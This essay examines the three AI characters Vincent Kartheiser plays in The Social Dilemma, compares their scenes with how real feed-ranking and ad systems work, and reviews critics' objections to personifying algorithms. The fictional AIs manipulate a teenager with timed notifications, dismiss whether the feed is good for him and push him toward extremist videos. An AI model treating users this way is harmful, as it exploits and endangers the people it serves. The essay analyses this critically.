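# The three AI characters in Jeff Orlowski's The Social Dilemma

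## The fictional story and why Orlowski added it

*The Social Dilemma* is a 94-minute American docudrama from 2020 about how social media affects its users and their societies. Jeff Orlowski, who now goes by Jeff Orlowski-Yang, directed it and wrote it with Vickie Curtis and the film's editor, Davis Coombe. The documentary part consists mainly of interviews with people who used to design, run or finance products at Google, Facebook, Twitter and other technology companies. Between the interviews, Orlowski tells a fictional story about a family of five. The story includes three artificial intelligences who stand in a control room and decide what a teenage boy will see next on his phone. Vincent Kartheiser plays all three.

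The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on January 26, 2020, and Netflix released it on September 9. In the first 28 days, 38 million homes watched it. A later figure, more than 100 million people in 190 countries, comes from the Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), a podcast episode with Orlowski and his producer, Larissa Rhodes. The center is not a neutral source, since its co-founder Tristan Harris is the film's central interviewee. The film won two Emmys in 2021, which the Television Academy's *Davis Coombe* page lists as awards for editing and for nonfiction writing, although much of the script is fiction.

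Orlowski came to the subject after two films about climate change, *Chasing Ice* (2012), on retreating glaciers, and *Chasing Coral* (2017), on dying reefs. He had been at Stanford from 2002 to 2007, and many of his friends there went on to work in Silicon Valley. In 2017 Harris, a Stanford acquaintance who had been a design ethicist at Google, began telling him that social media was an existential threat. Orlowski didn't see how it could be. He told The Almanac that he asked another college friend, Jeff Seibert, who had run product at Twitter, to fact-check the claim. Seibert was skeptical at first but came to share Harris's view. One interviewee called social media "a climate change of culture," a phrase Orlowski repeated for years, including in WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy* (2020).

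These people worried mostly about recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos and suggestions a user sees. Designers give each algorithm an objective, which is a quantity to maximize. In Off the Grid's podcast interview *Unpacking the Social Dilemma*, Curtis gives the example of an algorithm that uses the contents of your closet and the weather forecast to calculate the best outfit. It would choose different clothes depending on whether "best" meant warmest or smartest. On social media, Curtis says, the objective was to keep people on the platform. What the companies measure is usually called engagement, which includes clicks, comments, shares, viewing time and other countable activity.

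Orlowski explained the same thing in January 2021 to an audience at the bank Mizuho (*Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs*, 2021). Facebook once showed posts in the order in which people wrote them. Then the company let a computer rearrange them according to what held each user's attention. A user's time on the site might rise from 28 minutes a day to 34, to use illustrative numbers. Engineers could tell themselves the extra six minutes proved that the user liked the product. Time on the site was also easy to measure, and more of it made room for more advertising.

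### The family and the control room

Ben (Skyler Gisondo) is a teenager who can't leave his phone alone. His sister Isla (Sophia Hammons) is miserable over what people online think of her looks. Their older sister, Cassandra (Kara Hayward), has no phone and understands the problem better than anyone else in the house. Their mother (Barbara Gehring) and stepfather (Chris Grundy) try to set limits without really understanding it. At dinner the mother locks all the phones in a plastic container, and Isla smashes it open, cracking Ben's screen. The mother agrees to replace the screen if Ben stays off the phone for a week, but he gives in when he gets a notification that his ex-girlfriend is seeing someone new. He is then drawn into watching videos by the Extreme Center, an invented political movement, which soon turn into propaganda and conspiracy theories. He withdraws from his ordinary life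 and ends up at one of the movement's rallies. Counter-protesters arrive, Cassandra comes looking for him, and riot police detain them both.

Kartheiser's characters send that notification. Viewers of the television series *Mad Men* already knew Kartheiser as an ambitious young advertising man, and here he plays all three AIs as something close to technology executives. They watch and act on a hologram-like avatar of Ben, which represents the platform's predictive model of him. Curtis says on Off the Grid that the writers took this idea from technology insiders, who told them that a platform builds a model of each user from thousands of data points and constantly tests content against it. For most of the film, the AIs see Ben only as this avatar.

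Their roles come from Harris, who says in the film that technology companies pursue three goals. The engagement goal is to raise usage and keep people scrolling. The growth goal is to get them to come back and invite friends, who invite more friends. The advertising goal is to make as much money as possible from advertisements while pursuing the other two goals. Kartheiser's characters, Engagement AI, Growth AI and Advertising AI, are each named for the goal they pursue.

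Harris was describing companies' goals rather than separate minds, and Curtis describes the three AIs as a single piece of software. She says Orlowski's idea was to personify "the part of the algorithm that is taking care of one person." At different times, that part was trying to engage the user, sell something, or draw the user into more connections. On this account, the three men are one system doing three jobs, which is probably the best explanation for casting one actor. (Orlowski praises the result in the Mizuho talk but doesn't explain the casting.) The ending also fits this account. The three AIs merge into one figure, the avatar becomes a human Ben, and the two stare at each other.

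### Why give an algorithm a face

The filmmakers first turned to personification, presenting something that is not a person as a human character, to keep the film from being boring. The team had plenty of strong interviews, but they were exhausting to watch one after another, and some of the speakers relied heavily on Silicon Valley jargon. "We need some breath," Curtis remembers thinking. Connecticut College's *The Social Dilemma* reports that she told an alumni event that it is hard to sit and watch talking heads, however compelling the speakers are, and that "that's not what cinema is for." Orlowski reached the same view through test screenings. He told the Mizuho audience that the material was "really, really dense" and that viewers tire of nonstop talking. According to TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*, the team considered making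 a series and could have filled six to eight hours.

Orlowski's model for a solution was *The Big Short* (2015), Adam McKay's comedy-drama about the financial crisis, which occasionally stops its story so that someone can explain a financial product to the camera. He wanted to do the reverse and make a documentary that occasionally stops its explanations for a bit of story. He knew of documentaries that used reenactments, but those mostly acted out what an interviewee was describing. He called running a separate fictional plot alongside the interviews "a big gamble."

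Orlowski added the control room to give ordinary users some mental picture of "the invisible stuff happening on the other side of your screen," as he said at Sundance in an interview that appears in Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*. Boredom was a reason to add a family drama, but not to put AIs in it. He compared the

 problem with his climate films, which also dealt with things that people can't easily see. A year later, at Mizuho, he said more bluntly that "nobody knows what an algorithm is." He wanted to give people something to look at, which he called a visual metaphor.

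*The Social Dilemma* shares an aim with Orlowski's climate films but not a method. Melting ice is remote and slow, but a patient crew can film it. In the summer of 2008, Orlowski and a friend, Adam LeWinter, lived beside a glacier and kept cameras on it around the clock until a mass of ice comparable in volume to lower Manhattan broke away, which viewers could see in *Chasing Ice*. Curtis says that the team could have filmed enormous banks of computers for *The Social Dilemma*, but that nobody can relate to what the machines are doing. The control room therefore illustrates what the interviewees said rather than providing evidence as the glacier footage does, and viewers cannot check it against the actual software.

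After creating the characters inside the phone, Orlowski and Curtis decided that the audience also had to see their effect on one person's life. At the time they were reading many stories about young people, especially young men, whom YouTube's suggestions had apparently led from some hurt or loneliness into extremist groups. Those stories led them to create Ben. Giving him a family let the writers show other harms, with each member struggling with a different part of what Curtis calls "Big Social." She told TheWrap that existential problems are hard to film because "you can't point your camera at all of humanity." The writers could film a household instead. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Orlowski and Rhodes also chose a family because they wanted the broadest possible audience to recognize itself.

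The writers knew that the software they were turning into people was nothing like a person. Curtis told the Connecticut College audience that the algorithm is "radically indifferent" and "does not know that it's interacting with people." Orlowski says in Business Doc Europe's *BAFTA Feature Doc longlist* that the team nicknamed the film "Frankenstein" during production because the engineers hadn't realized they were building a monster. Three scheming men are an awkward way to depict indifference, a criticism made in Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity* and elsewhere.

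Orlowski wanted to change how people feel when they pick up a phone. He told the Mizuho audience that he hoped viewers would picture Kartheiser on the other side of it and ask why a notification had come at that moment. His Sundance interviewer, who had seen the film the day before, reported feeling uncomfortable and second-guessing familiar habits, but not using the phone any differently. Orlowski seemed content with that, and called awareness the first step. Amelia Hruby, who hosts Off the Grid, credits the film with a larger effect. Hruby recalls that people didn't talk about "the algorithm" as a sentient thing before the film, and that they did so everywhere afterwards. This is one person's impression, and other causes could easily explain such a shift, but portraying an algorithm as a person does encourage people to talk about it that way.

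### Fitting the drama to the interviews

Orlowski says combining the documentary and the fictional story was one of the hardest things his team has done. In The Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, he explains that this was difficult because the filmmakers were still learning the subject while they wrote. Each new interview could change the documentary's argument and the order of its topics, and the family's story then had to change to match. To deal with this, they hired a storyboard artist to sketch every scene of the draft script. Coombe's edit included the sketches where the drama would go, so the team could watch a rough version of the whole film before shooting any of the fiction. They kept changing the script up to and during the shoot.

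One detail in the plot came directly from an interview. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization, told the filmmakers that he had resorted to a Kitchen Safe, a plastic container with a time lock, to keep himself away from his phone. Orlowski thought it remarkable that someone who understood the system so well still needed a locked box. The writers put the box on Ben's family's table, and in the drama's most farcical moment, Isla attacks it to get at a phone. The product had appeared on *Shark Tank*, a television show on which inventors pitch to investors, and the team found the real footage and cut it into the film.

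The documentary and the drama had different cinematographers, who didn't meet until the Sundance premiere. John Behrens had been shooting interviews and other documentary footage for almost two years when Jonathan Pope joined to shoot the drama. Both described the work to Morris (2021) in *Behrens, Pope on Lensing the Emmy-Nominated Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’*. Pope received a full cut with Behrens's footage in place and storyboards in the gaps. His instructions were to give the fiction its own look rather than match the documentary, so that viewers would always know which of the two they were watching. Because Behrens had used standard spherical lenses, Pope chose anamorphic ones, which squeeze a wide image onto the frame and give it a distinctive look.

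Pope's interview also gives the most concrete account of how the crew filmed Kartheiser arguing with himself. The crew filmed the family in Colorado while the production designer, Adam Wheatley, prepared the control room in Los Angeles. Pope wanted large camera movements in that room, but separate takes of one actor in three places line up only if the camera follows exactly the same path each time. The crew therefore used a motion control rig, a motorized mount that repeats a programmed move. They planned to play Kartheiser a timing track so that he would know when to speak and when to leave room for his own replies, but his timing was so reliable that they dropped the track and let him work from memory. Body doubles stood in for shots that didn't show his face more than once.

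The wall behind Kartheiser was harder to get right than the acting. Wheatley had stretched white fabric across an opening at the back, but every light on Kartheiser also lit the fabric, so the crew replaced it with black. To suggest a world of activity beyond the room, they tried Christmas lights, then wooden cut-outs with lamps behind them, and finally programmable LED tubes, starting with eight and ending with about forty.

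In March and April 2020, Orlowski made changes to the film that he had wanted since the Sundance premiere and added material on the coronavirus. Asked later that year about the interviews with an addiction doctor's children, he said he wished he had talked to more kids. On the November 2021 podcast, he and Rhodes said that if they were making the film then, they would include more researchers and academics, activists, and people whom social media had directly harmed. All of these would be additions to the interviews, and the episode's published takeaways include no second thoughts about the three AIs.

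## How the three AIs steer Ben, and how real feeds work

### Keeping Ben scrolling

When the three AIs first appear, Ben is scrolling through his feed and starting to lose interest. One of them notices that his scrolling is slowing down and that he is near the end of his average session length. They show him fewer ads and fewer posts from friends and family, and then try a video, "the most epic fails of the year." It works, so they line up another video and squeeze in a sneaker ad before it. (All three have Kartheiser's voice, and Scraps from the Loft (2020), in an unofficial transcript of the film, labels many of their lines simply "AI.")

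Platforms do collect this kind of information. Seibert says in the film that companies record which image you stop at and how long you look at it. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest company to check because it published much of its feed software in 2023 and a new version in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's notes to its code (2026) list the actions that the software predicts for each post, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and "dwell," which means lingering on the post.

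One of the AIs says "let me just test" before playing the video, but a test on Ben alone can't show much, since he might have kept scrolling anyway. Sandy Parakilas, who worked at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, says in the film that companies constantly run small experiments on their users. In these experiments, called A/B tests, engineers give a change to a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group that didn't get it. The scene is closer to what engineers call exploration, which means recommending something new to find out whether the user likes it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes a trade-off between exploration and the safer choice of recommending what the user already likes.

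### How software picks the next post

The AIs in the film seem to choose the video by instinct, whereas X's software chooses posts in stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these stages through the code that the company released in 2025. Each time a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then estimate how the user would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are unsafe, too old or already familiar to the user, and the software finally mixes the highest-ranked posts with ads and other suggestions.

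The models predict reactions such as likes and comments because engineers can measure them easily and immediately. A company may care about advertising income, user satisfaction or the health of society, but Narayanan points out that engineers have no good way to connect those goals to each choice of which post to show someone.

To rank the posts, X's software combines the predictions into a single score:

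score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The weights set how much each action counts. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15. Ben has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% and 3%.

Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35

Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.03) = 0.50

Post B goes first, although Ben is four times as likely to like post A. With these probabilities, B ranks above A only if a comment is worth more than 7.5 likes. If the company cut the weight of a comment to 5, A would score 0.25 and B 0.20, so A would go first even though Ben hadn't changed.

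Real weights have been just as lopsided. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. X kept the same kind of formula in its 2026 system but lowered a reply's weight to 5 in the weights it published that August.

In the film, Seibert describes this arrangement as giving the computer a "goal state" and letting it learn how to get there. Seibert adds that no one really understands what the computers are doing to reach the goal. In the formula, people at the company set the weights by hand and the computer learns to estimate the probabilities, so that description is fair for the probabilities but not for the weights.

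The control room also lacks the deductions that are an important part of real ranking formulas, and Kartheiser's characters worry about annoying Ben only once he has gone. X gives negative weights to actions such as muting, blocking and reporting, so a post that seems likely to annoy the user drops down the feed. In 2023 a predicted "not interested in this tweet" already had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it let users improve their feeds by complaining. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a sample formula with deductions for clickbait and low-quality news, and stresses that no real platform optimizes only for engagement.

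### The nudge, the auction and the typing dots

In the next scene, Ben is on a break at school, and his friends are urging him to talk to a girl named Rebecca. The AIs know about the break from his calendar. They send him a notification that his friend Tyler has just joined and that he should "say hi with a wave." Then, because GPS shows that Rebecca is near Ben, they show him one of her posts, which gives him less reason to walk over to her.

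Companies do design notifications to bring people back. Seibert's example in the film is the email announcing that a friend has tagged you in a photo. Including the photo would be easier for you, but it would remove your reason to open the site. But Narayanan cites a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over the course of a year, so interrupting Ben at every break might be a poor strategy even for Engagement AI.

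While Ben looks at his phone, Advertising AI holds an auction with 468 bidders. A hair wax called Deep Fade wins at 3.262 cents per impression, meaning one ad shown once to one user. Advertisers usually think in prices per thousand impressions, which here is $32.62. At that rate Ben has to see 31 ads before the platform earns a dollar from him, so Advertising AI needs him to stay for a while.

Real platforms auction their advertising space too. Advertisers set their budgets and target audiences in advance, and software settles each auction in a fraction of a second. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because platforms such as Facebook also estimate how likely the user is to respond. Deep Fade has bought only a chance to show Ben something, although Advertising AI boasts of having "sold Ben." Facebook's reply to the film, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), makes the same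 point when it says that businesses that buy ads "don't know who you are."

Ben then comments on Rebecca's post, and she begins to answer. One AI wants him to know that she is typing "so we don't lose him," and another switches on an ellipsis. When Ben starts a comment of his own and stops, they offer him emojis. He picks the fire. (One of the AIs had been hoping for the eggplant.)

This scene has the least to do with recommendation algorithms, because it shows the AIs doing designers' work. Typing dots are usually a fixed feature that a designer has built for everyone, and no program selects them for Ben at that moment. Narayanan writes that social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, whose expertise is useful for designing interfaces. Very little of that expertise goes into the recommendation algorithms, which mostly search for patterns in what people have done.

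### Bringing Ben back

When Ben gives up his phone for a week, the AIs don't know where he is. They wonder whether they showed him too many posts from friends and family, or too many ads. They switch to "resurrection mode," their term for bringing an inactive user back to the app. They try tagged photos, invitations, current events and even a direct message from Rebecca, but none of these work.

Growth AI then looks for people like Ben and finds 13,694 "behaving just like him in his region." Another AI asks what is trending with these people and calculates that Extreme Center content has a 62.3% chance of producing long-term engagement, which it considers too low to lead with. Growth AI remembers that Ben liked all the posts of a girl named Ana for months and then abruptly stopped. It calculates that a notification about her has a 92.3% chance of resurrection. The AIs add her "new friend"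 to the message, Ben's phone vibrates, and he picks it up.

Comparing Ben with similar users is the most realistic thing the AIs do. According to Narayanan, most major recommendation algorithms predict how someone will react to a post from how similar people reacted to similar posts. The software can compare people by whom they follow or by their age and location, but past behavior matters most because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years could easily leave a record of more than half a million videos, including the ones they skipped. Location is most useful when a person has just joined and the platform has little other data, so a real system would probably give Ben's region less weight than Growth AI does.

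X's software turns each user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and looks for the posts that best match the user. The user's list is the nearest real equivalent of Ben's avatar. Machine Vision UiB's *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)*, an entry in a scholarly database, interprets the line about the 13,694 as sorting people into types. Software of this kind doesn't need types, because it can treat similarity as a matter of degree. It also doesn't need a theory of Ben's personality, although Growth AI's phrase "psychometric doppelgangers" suggests that it does.

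The 92.3% is the chance that Ben will come back at all, and the 62.3% is the chance that he will stay interested for a long time, so it makes sense for the AIs to use Ana first and politics later. If the lower figure assumes that he has already returned, the chance that both tactics will work is about 57.5%.

No real company could predict one boy's behavior with such confidence. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the algorithm recommends, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. News of an ex-girlfriend should do much better than an average post, but 92.3% is still hard to believe. Recommendation algorithms predict the behavior of large groups accurately but are often wrong about individuals. Long-term engagement is especially hard to study because companies can rarely wait six months for the result of an A/B test.

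### Selling the Extreme Center

After Ben returns and the others dismiss Growth AI's question about whether the feed is good for him, the AIs turn to Extreme Center videos. Ben skips soccer practice to watch them. One AI concludes that he "absolutely loves it," and the AIs find him a new vlogger and start promoting rallies in his area.

The closest real counterpart is YouTube, whose main objective, in Narayanan's account, is expected watch time. A video that Ben ignores earns nothing, one that he abandons after a minute earns a minute, and a long harangue that he watches to the end earns its full length. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012 and got a great many misleading thumbnails. Watch time fixed part of that problem, but it can't distinguish an hour that Ben will be glad of from one that he will regret. (Whether such recommendations actually radicalize people is a separate question.)

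The rally promotion fits real practice less well. Facebook recommended political groups for years, but in 2020 it temporarily stopped doing so in the United States. In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2023) said it decided early in 2021 to keep the restriction and extend it worldwide.

Ben's attention also becomes more expensive. Advertising AI now has 840 bidders, and a weapons manufacturer pays 4.35 cents for an impression. That is $43.50 per thousand, a third more than the hair wax company paid. The obvious implication is that extremist content raises the price of ads, although a later impression sells for only 3.4 cents. Real advertisers are often nervous about appearing next to such material, and X's 2026 code includes "brand-safety" checks on where ads go. On a real feed, a boy who watches only the Extreme Center might therefore attract fewer bidders.

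After the police detain Ben, Growth AI suggests something called Flat Earth Football Club, and Engagement AI objects to showing him sports updates because "he doesn't engage." Ben was on the soccer team before he began spending his afternoons watching videos. The data about him are accurate, but they describe him after the AIs have helped to change him. Narayanan thinks many of social media's effects come from loops like this one, in which the software and the user respond to each other, so it is a mistake to blame only one of them.

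### One calculation for everyone

In the film, three men work on Ben full time, while real software applies the same models to millions of users at once, and only the data about each user differ. Real software also makes its choices without the kind of discussion Kartheiser's characters have when they weigh politics against Ana. X's ranking model, for example, scores each post without reference to the other candidates, and a later step sorts the scores.

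Language models have complicated this a little since the film came out. X based its current ranking model on Grok, a large language model (LLM) from its sister company xAI, and Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 system also used Grok to label and moderate posts. They quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook and Instagram. A feed can therefore contain software that can write a paragraph about Ben, but X's ranking model still produces probabilities. Outsiders can't inspect everything around that model. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the 2025 code depended on models, lists or settings that X had not released.

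Harris defended the division into three characters in October 2020, telling Kantrowitz in *'Social Dilemma' Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film* that it was "really not far from the truth at all." His main example was People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests friends. An early insider had told him that users who added friends on their own tended to stop at around 150. Harris said that wasn't enough for the company's growth team, so it built software to suggest the people who would get each user to use Facebook the most.

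The story is secondhand, and it is about a team of employees rather than an AI. But the published code partly supports Harris. X's system takes ads and suggestions of whom to follow from separate sources and mixes them with the ranked posts. Brown likewise distinguishes the algorithms that choose posts from those that deliver ads or recommend friends. Separate programs do perform something like the three jobs, although there are many more than three programs. The jobs also overlap more than the characters' names suggest. In Harris's example, the growth team picked friends for the engagement they would produce, so Growth AI and Engagement AI would have chosen the same people.

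### Facebook's reply

Facebook replied to the film in October 2020, the month after its Netflix release, according to the NZ Herald. The company complained that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism" and portrays algorithms as "mad." It said its algorithms showed people relevant posts and ads, much as Netflix's algorithm recommended *The Social Dilemma* to people who might like it.

Facebook's most specific claim was that its News Feed teams had no incentive to build features that increased time spent. As evidence, it cited a 2018 change that favored "meaningful social interactions" over things like viral videos and reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day.

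With that change, Facebook was trying to promote posts from friends and family, which the AIs cut back in their first scene. But the company still ranked posts by engagement. Narayanan pieced the new formula together from public descriptions and from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. It was another weighted sum of predicted reactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high.

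Facebook could therefore give up millions of hours of viewing and still optimize for engagement. Its reply answers Seibert and Kendall fairly well, since they talk in the film about time, but it answers the control room scenes less well, because the AIs there also want Ben to comment, make connections and come back. Facebook also cared whether people came back. In early 2021, according to Narayanan, it trained a model to demote posts that users would judge "bad for the world." The model succeeded, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook adopted a weaker version.

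Meta's later statements are more qualified. When Senator Chris Coons asked which metrics set goals for the News Feed team, Meta answered in 2023 that the employees who developed its apps had many goals, including safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content. It denied trying to keep people on the service "for a particular length of time." Coons also asked whether Harris was right that Facebook relied on the number of sessions and growth in weekly users instead, and Meta referred him to its previous answer.

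Court cases in 2026 revealed more about Meta's goals for time spent. In a deposition quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals," but said that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. At a trial in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram, which Meta also owns. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that the list projected a rise in daily use from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The six-minute increase happens to match the gain in Orlowski's made-up example at Mizuho.

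Lanier contrasted such documents with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that Instagram employees had no goals to increase time spent. Education Week (2026) wrote that the documents seemed to contradict that statement. In another document, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that time was a proxy for whether people found the product valuable. According to the broadcaster KQ2, he said that Instagram now focuses on "utility and value."

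Facebook's claim about its News Feed teams may still have been true in 2020, since the documents are about Instagram and a milestone may be a forecast rather than a target. But the documents make the reply look carefully worded. A company can avoid paying one team to increase time spent while its executives closely track users' minutes in the app. And a proxy for value that rises whenever people scroll for longer is fairly similar to the number that Engagement AI watches.

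## The dispute over giving the algorithm a human face

Some critics who agreed with much of what the film's interviewees said still objected to Kartheiser's characters. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, admired the interviews but thought the three AIs undermined them. The experts explain that algorithms can do terrible harm without anyone wanting them to, and that software makes choices very differently from people. But in the drama, "three guys" ask each other whether to nudge a teenager and cheerfully agree. Raicu called this perhaps the most egregious choice the filmmakers made. She suspected that some viewers wouldn't realize the men were AIs until the end of the film, and maybe not even then.

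Some journalists described the characters in ways that blur whether they are software or people. An interviewer from Science & Film called them "the three men in the background," and Orlowski didn't correct the phrase. Casey Newton, in The Verge's *What 'The Social Dilemma' misunderstands about social networks* (2020), wrote of a "trio of sociopaths working inside an unnamed social network," which sounds like a description of employees. This is weak evidence of confusion, since the characters look like men and the interviewer probably understood what they represented. But journalists watch films closely as part of their job, so they are a poor guide to how a distracted viewer at home understood the characters.

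### Software that schemes

Raicu's main complaint is about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that may lack them. Kantrowitz put the same complaint to Harris, asking why the film portrays the systems as three guys standing there if there is no cabal, only systems that nobody fully understands. Harris pointed out that he was a subject of the film, not its director, and then said, "I think that's a fair critique." But he also defended the script, saying that, as he understood it, the writers meant the characters to be "amoral algorithms," each maximizing its own goal. If there was a little "mustache twirling" in the portrayal, he said, perhaps he hadn't picked up on it.

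The script makes the AIs sound only partly like machines. In the transcript from Scraps from the Loft, lines such as "Decreasing ad load" and "Activating ellipsis" could come from a machine's log. But when Ben picks up his phone again, one AI claps and shouts "Bam! We're back!" and another says, "Let's get back to making money, boys." Late in the film a distorted voice, presumably one of theirs, says "Poor sucker." A program that maximizes clicks has no use for contempt, yet the contempt is already in the script, before Kartheiser's performance adds anything.

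Raicu's contrast between sensible interviews and a silly drama also overstates how sensible the interviews are. Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, says on camera that the algorithm "has a mind of its own." Harris says that a bicycle just sits there waiting, whereas social media "wants things from you" and has "its own goals." He talked the same way after the film came out, saying on the podcast *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020; the second author is the producer Keiran Harris) that AIs invent notifications to "lure you back into another addictive spiral." The control room contradicts some of the interviewees but illustrates what others say quite faithfully.

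Orlowski belongs with the second group. He told Science & Film that these are not neutral tools and that "they have their own intentions and their own goals." "Goals" is defensible if it means objectives, but "intentions" suggests that the software also knows what it is doing and why. And "their own" is misleading about both, because people at the company choose the objective. His co-writer was more careful. Curtis, who called the algorithm "radically indifferent," told the Connecticut College audience that it chases attention, "not because it wants anything bad for humans." (In the same talk she called what the insiders had built "three billion-tentacled monsters.")

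One stretch of the film comes close to answering the objection. After the AIs lose track of Ben and switch to resurrection mode, Orlowski cuts to Harris, who says that people hear "AI" and picture Arnold Schwarzenegger as the Terminator, and so miss the AI that already runs the world. Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's like button, then says that "even talking about 'an AI' is just a metaphor." He explains that the companies have enormous rooms of connected computers running many programs at once. An attentive viewer therefore gets a correction to the control room scene within seconds of seeing it. But Rosenstein is discussing the phrase "an AI" rather than the characters Kartheiser plays, and the three men return a few speakers later, looking for Ben.

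People who liked the scenes agreed with Raicu about their effect. In AI and Faith's *A Screenwriter and a Computer Scientist Critique The Social Dilemma*, the screenwriter Craig Detweiler says that a face and body make AI seem "more threatening and maybe even malevolent," which he considers good drama. Gilad Berenstein, a technology entrepreneur, found the "sinister and deliberative face" disturbing and thought it worked very well. The scenes succeed if they were meant to frighten people into thinking about their phones. But Berenstein already knew how such algorithms work and what the face stood for, which many viewers would be learning from the film.

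### Whether the feed is good for Ben

The most disputed exchange lasts only a few seconds and comes just after Ben returns to the app. One AI wants to get back to making money, Growth AI adds "connecting Ben with the entire world," and the third says it is giving him all the information he might like. Growth AI then asks whether the others ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben. Both say no, one with a slight chuckle, and "I Put a Spell on You" begins to play.

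When Growth AI asks whether the AIs ever wonder about Ben's welfare, "no" is literally the right answer, because an optimizer doesn't wonder and a ranking formula needn't include any measure of how well his life is going. The joke quickly conveys a difficult idea, that harm can come from something the designers left out. But software with nothing in its objective about Ben's welfare wouldn't raise the question or find it funny. To laugh, the AI has to understand the question and not care, which is callousness and requires a mind.

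Sandra Peter and Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney object especially to this moment of introspection. In their podcast episode *The Social Dilemma and platforms on The Future, This Week*, they say it suggests that the algorithm "could have the capacity to step back and change," and that someone could fix things by instilling a few ethics in it. They are right to reject the first idea. The second has some support, since Facebook's model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world" shows that engineers can add something besides engagement to a feed. But people at Facebook decided how much the addition would count, and chose the weaker version, while in the film Growth AI takes its question to other AIs.

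David Henderson, an economist writing for the Hoover Institution, doubts that the answer has to be no. He asks why a company would push people toward things that conflict with their goals and values when it is surely easier to sell them things that fit. On this view, a better-informed Advertising AI would mostly waste less of Ben's time. That is a reasonable defense of advertising hair wax to Ben, but a weaker defense of Engagement AI, which wants his time rather than his satisfaction.

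The lines just before the question suggest that the scene is better read as satire of a technology company. "Connecting Ben with the entire world" sounds like Facebook's old mission of making the world "more open and connected," which Harris quotes to Kantrowitz. The AIs talk like managers repeating company slogans, and Growth AI sounds like the uneasy employee at the meeting. Harris was once that employee at Google, where, as he describes earlier in the film, he circulated a presentation about the company's moral responsibility for people's attention. Many colleagues wrote back to agree, but then nothing happened. The satire is sharp and probably fair, but it explains much less about an algorithm than about a company.

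### Who gets the blame

Some critics argue that giving the algorithm a human face shifts blame away from the people who built it. The New Republic observed that Orlowski introduces his wealthy insiders as ordinary men who are nervous on camera, while the film's only villain is fictional. Peter and Riemer similarly complain that nobody from the social network appears in the drama, so the algorithm seems accountable instead of the company. They add that real companies would welcome this, because they also like to blame their algorithms.

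In the interviews, people are in charge. Kendall recalls Facebook's staff talking about giving Zuckerberg dials, so that he could turn up the number of users in Korea one day and the advertising the next. Orlowski told Science & Film that this kind of control was among the things that "freaked me out the most." In the drama, however, no one controls the AIs, who operate the console themselves. Detweiler, praising the scenes, describes "the three characters 'turning the dials'" on a user. If this echoes Kendall, an attentive viewer has remembered the software, rather than Zuckerberg, turning the dials, which is exactly the shift that worries Peter and Riemer.

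In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Zachary Loeb, then a doctoral student in the history and sociology of science, directs the complaint at the interviewees instead. He notices that an insider will proudly take credit for an invention in one scene and say in the next that no one is really to blame for it. Loeb compares them to arsonists offering fire safety tips. A reformed arsonist may know useful things about fire, but Loeb would rather hear from the scholars who had warned about these technologies from outside the industry, and he names ten of them, including Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin. None of the ten appears in the film. Loeb's argument doesn't depend on Kartheiser's characters, which he mentions only as "creepy." But they give the audience someone else to dislike, which makes it easier for the insiders to escape blame.

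Loeb also thinks the fiction let Orlowski avoid politics. The Extreme Center rejects both left and right, so Ben can fall for it without the filmmakers having to say where a boy like him would probably end up, which Loeb guesses is the far right. Loeb argues that an algorithm may be unable to tell a movement for racial justice from one that wants a race war, but a filmmaker can, and shouldn't copy the algorithm's neutrality.

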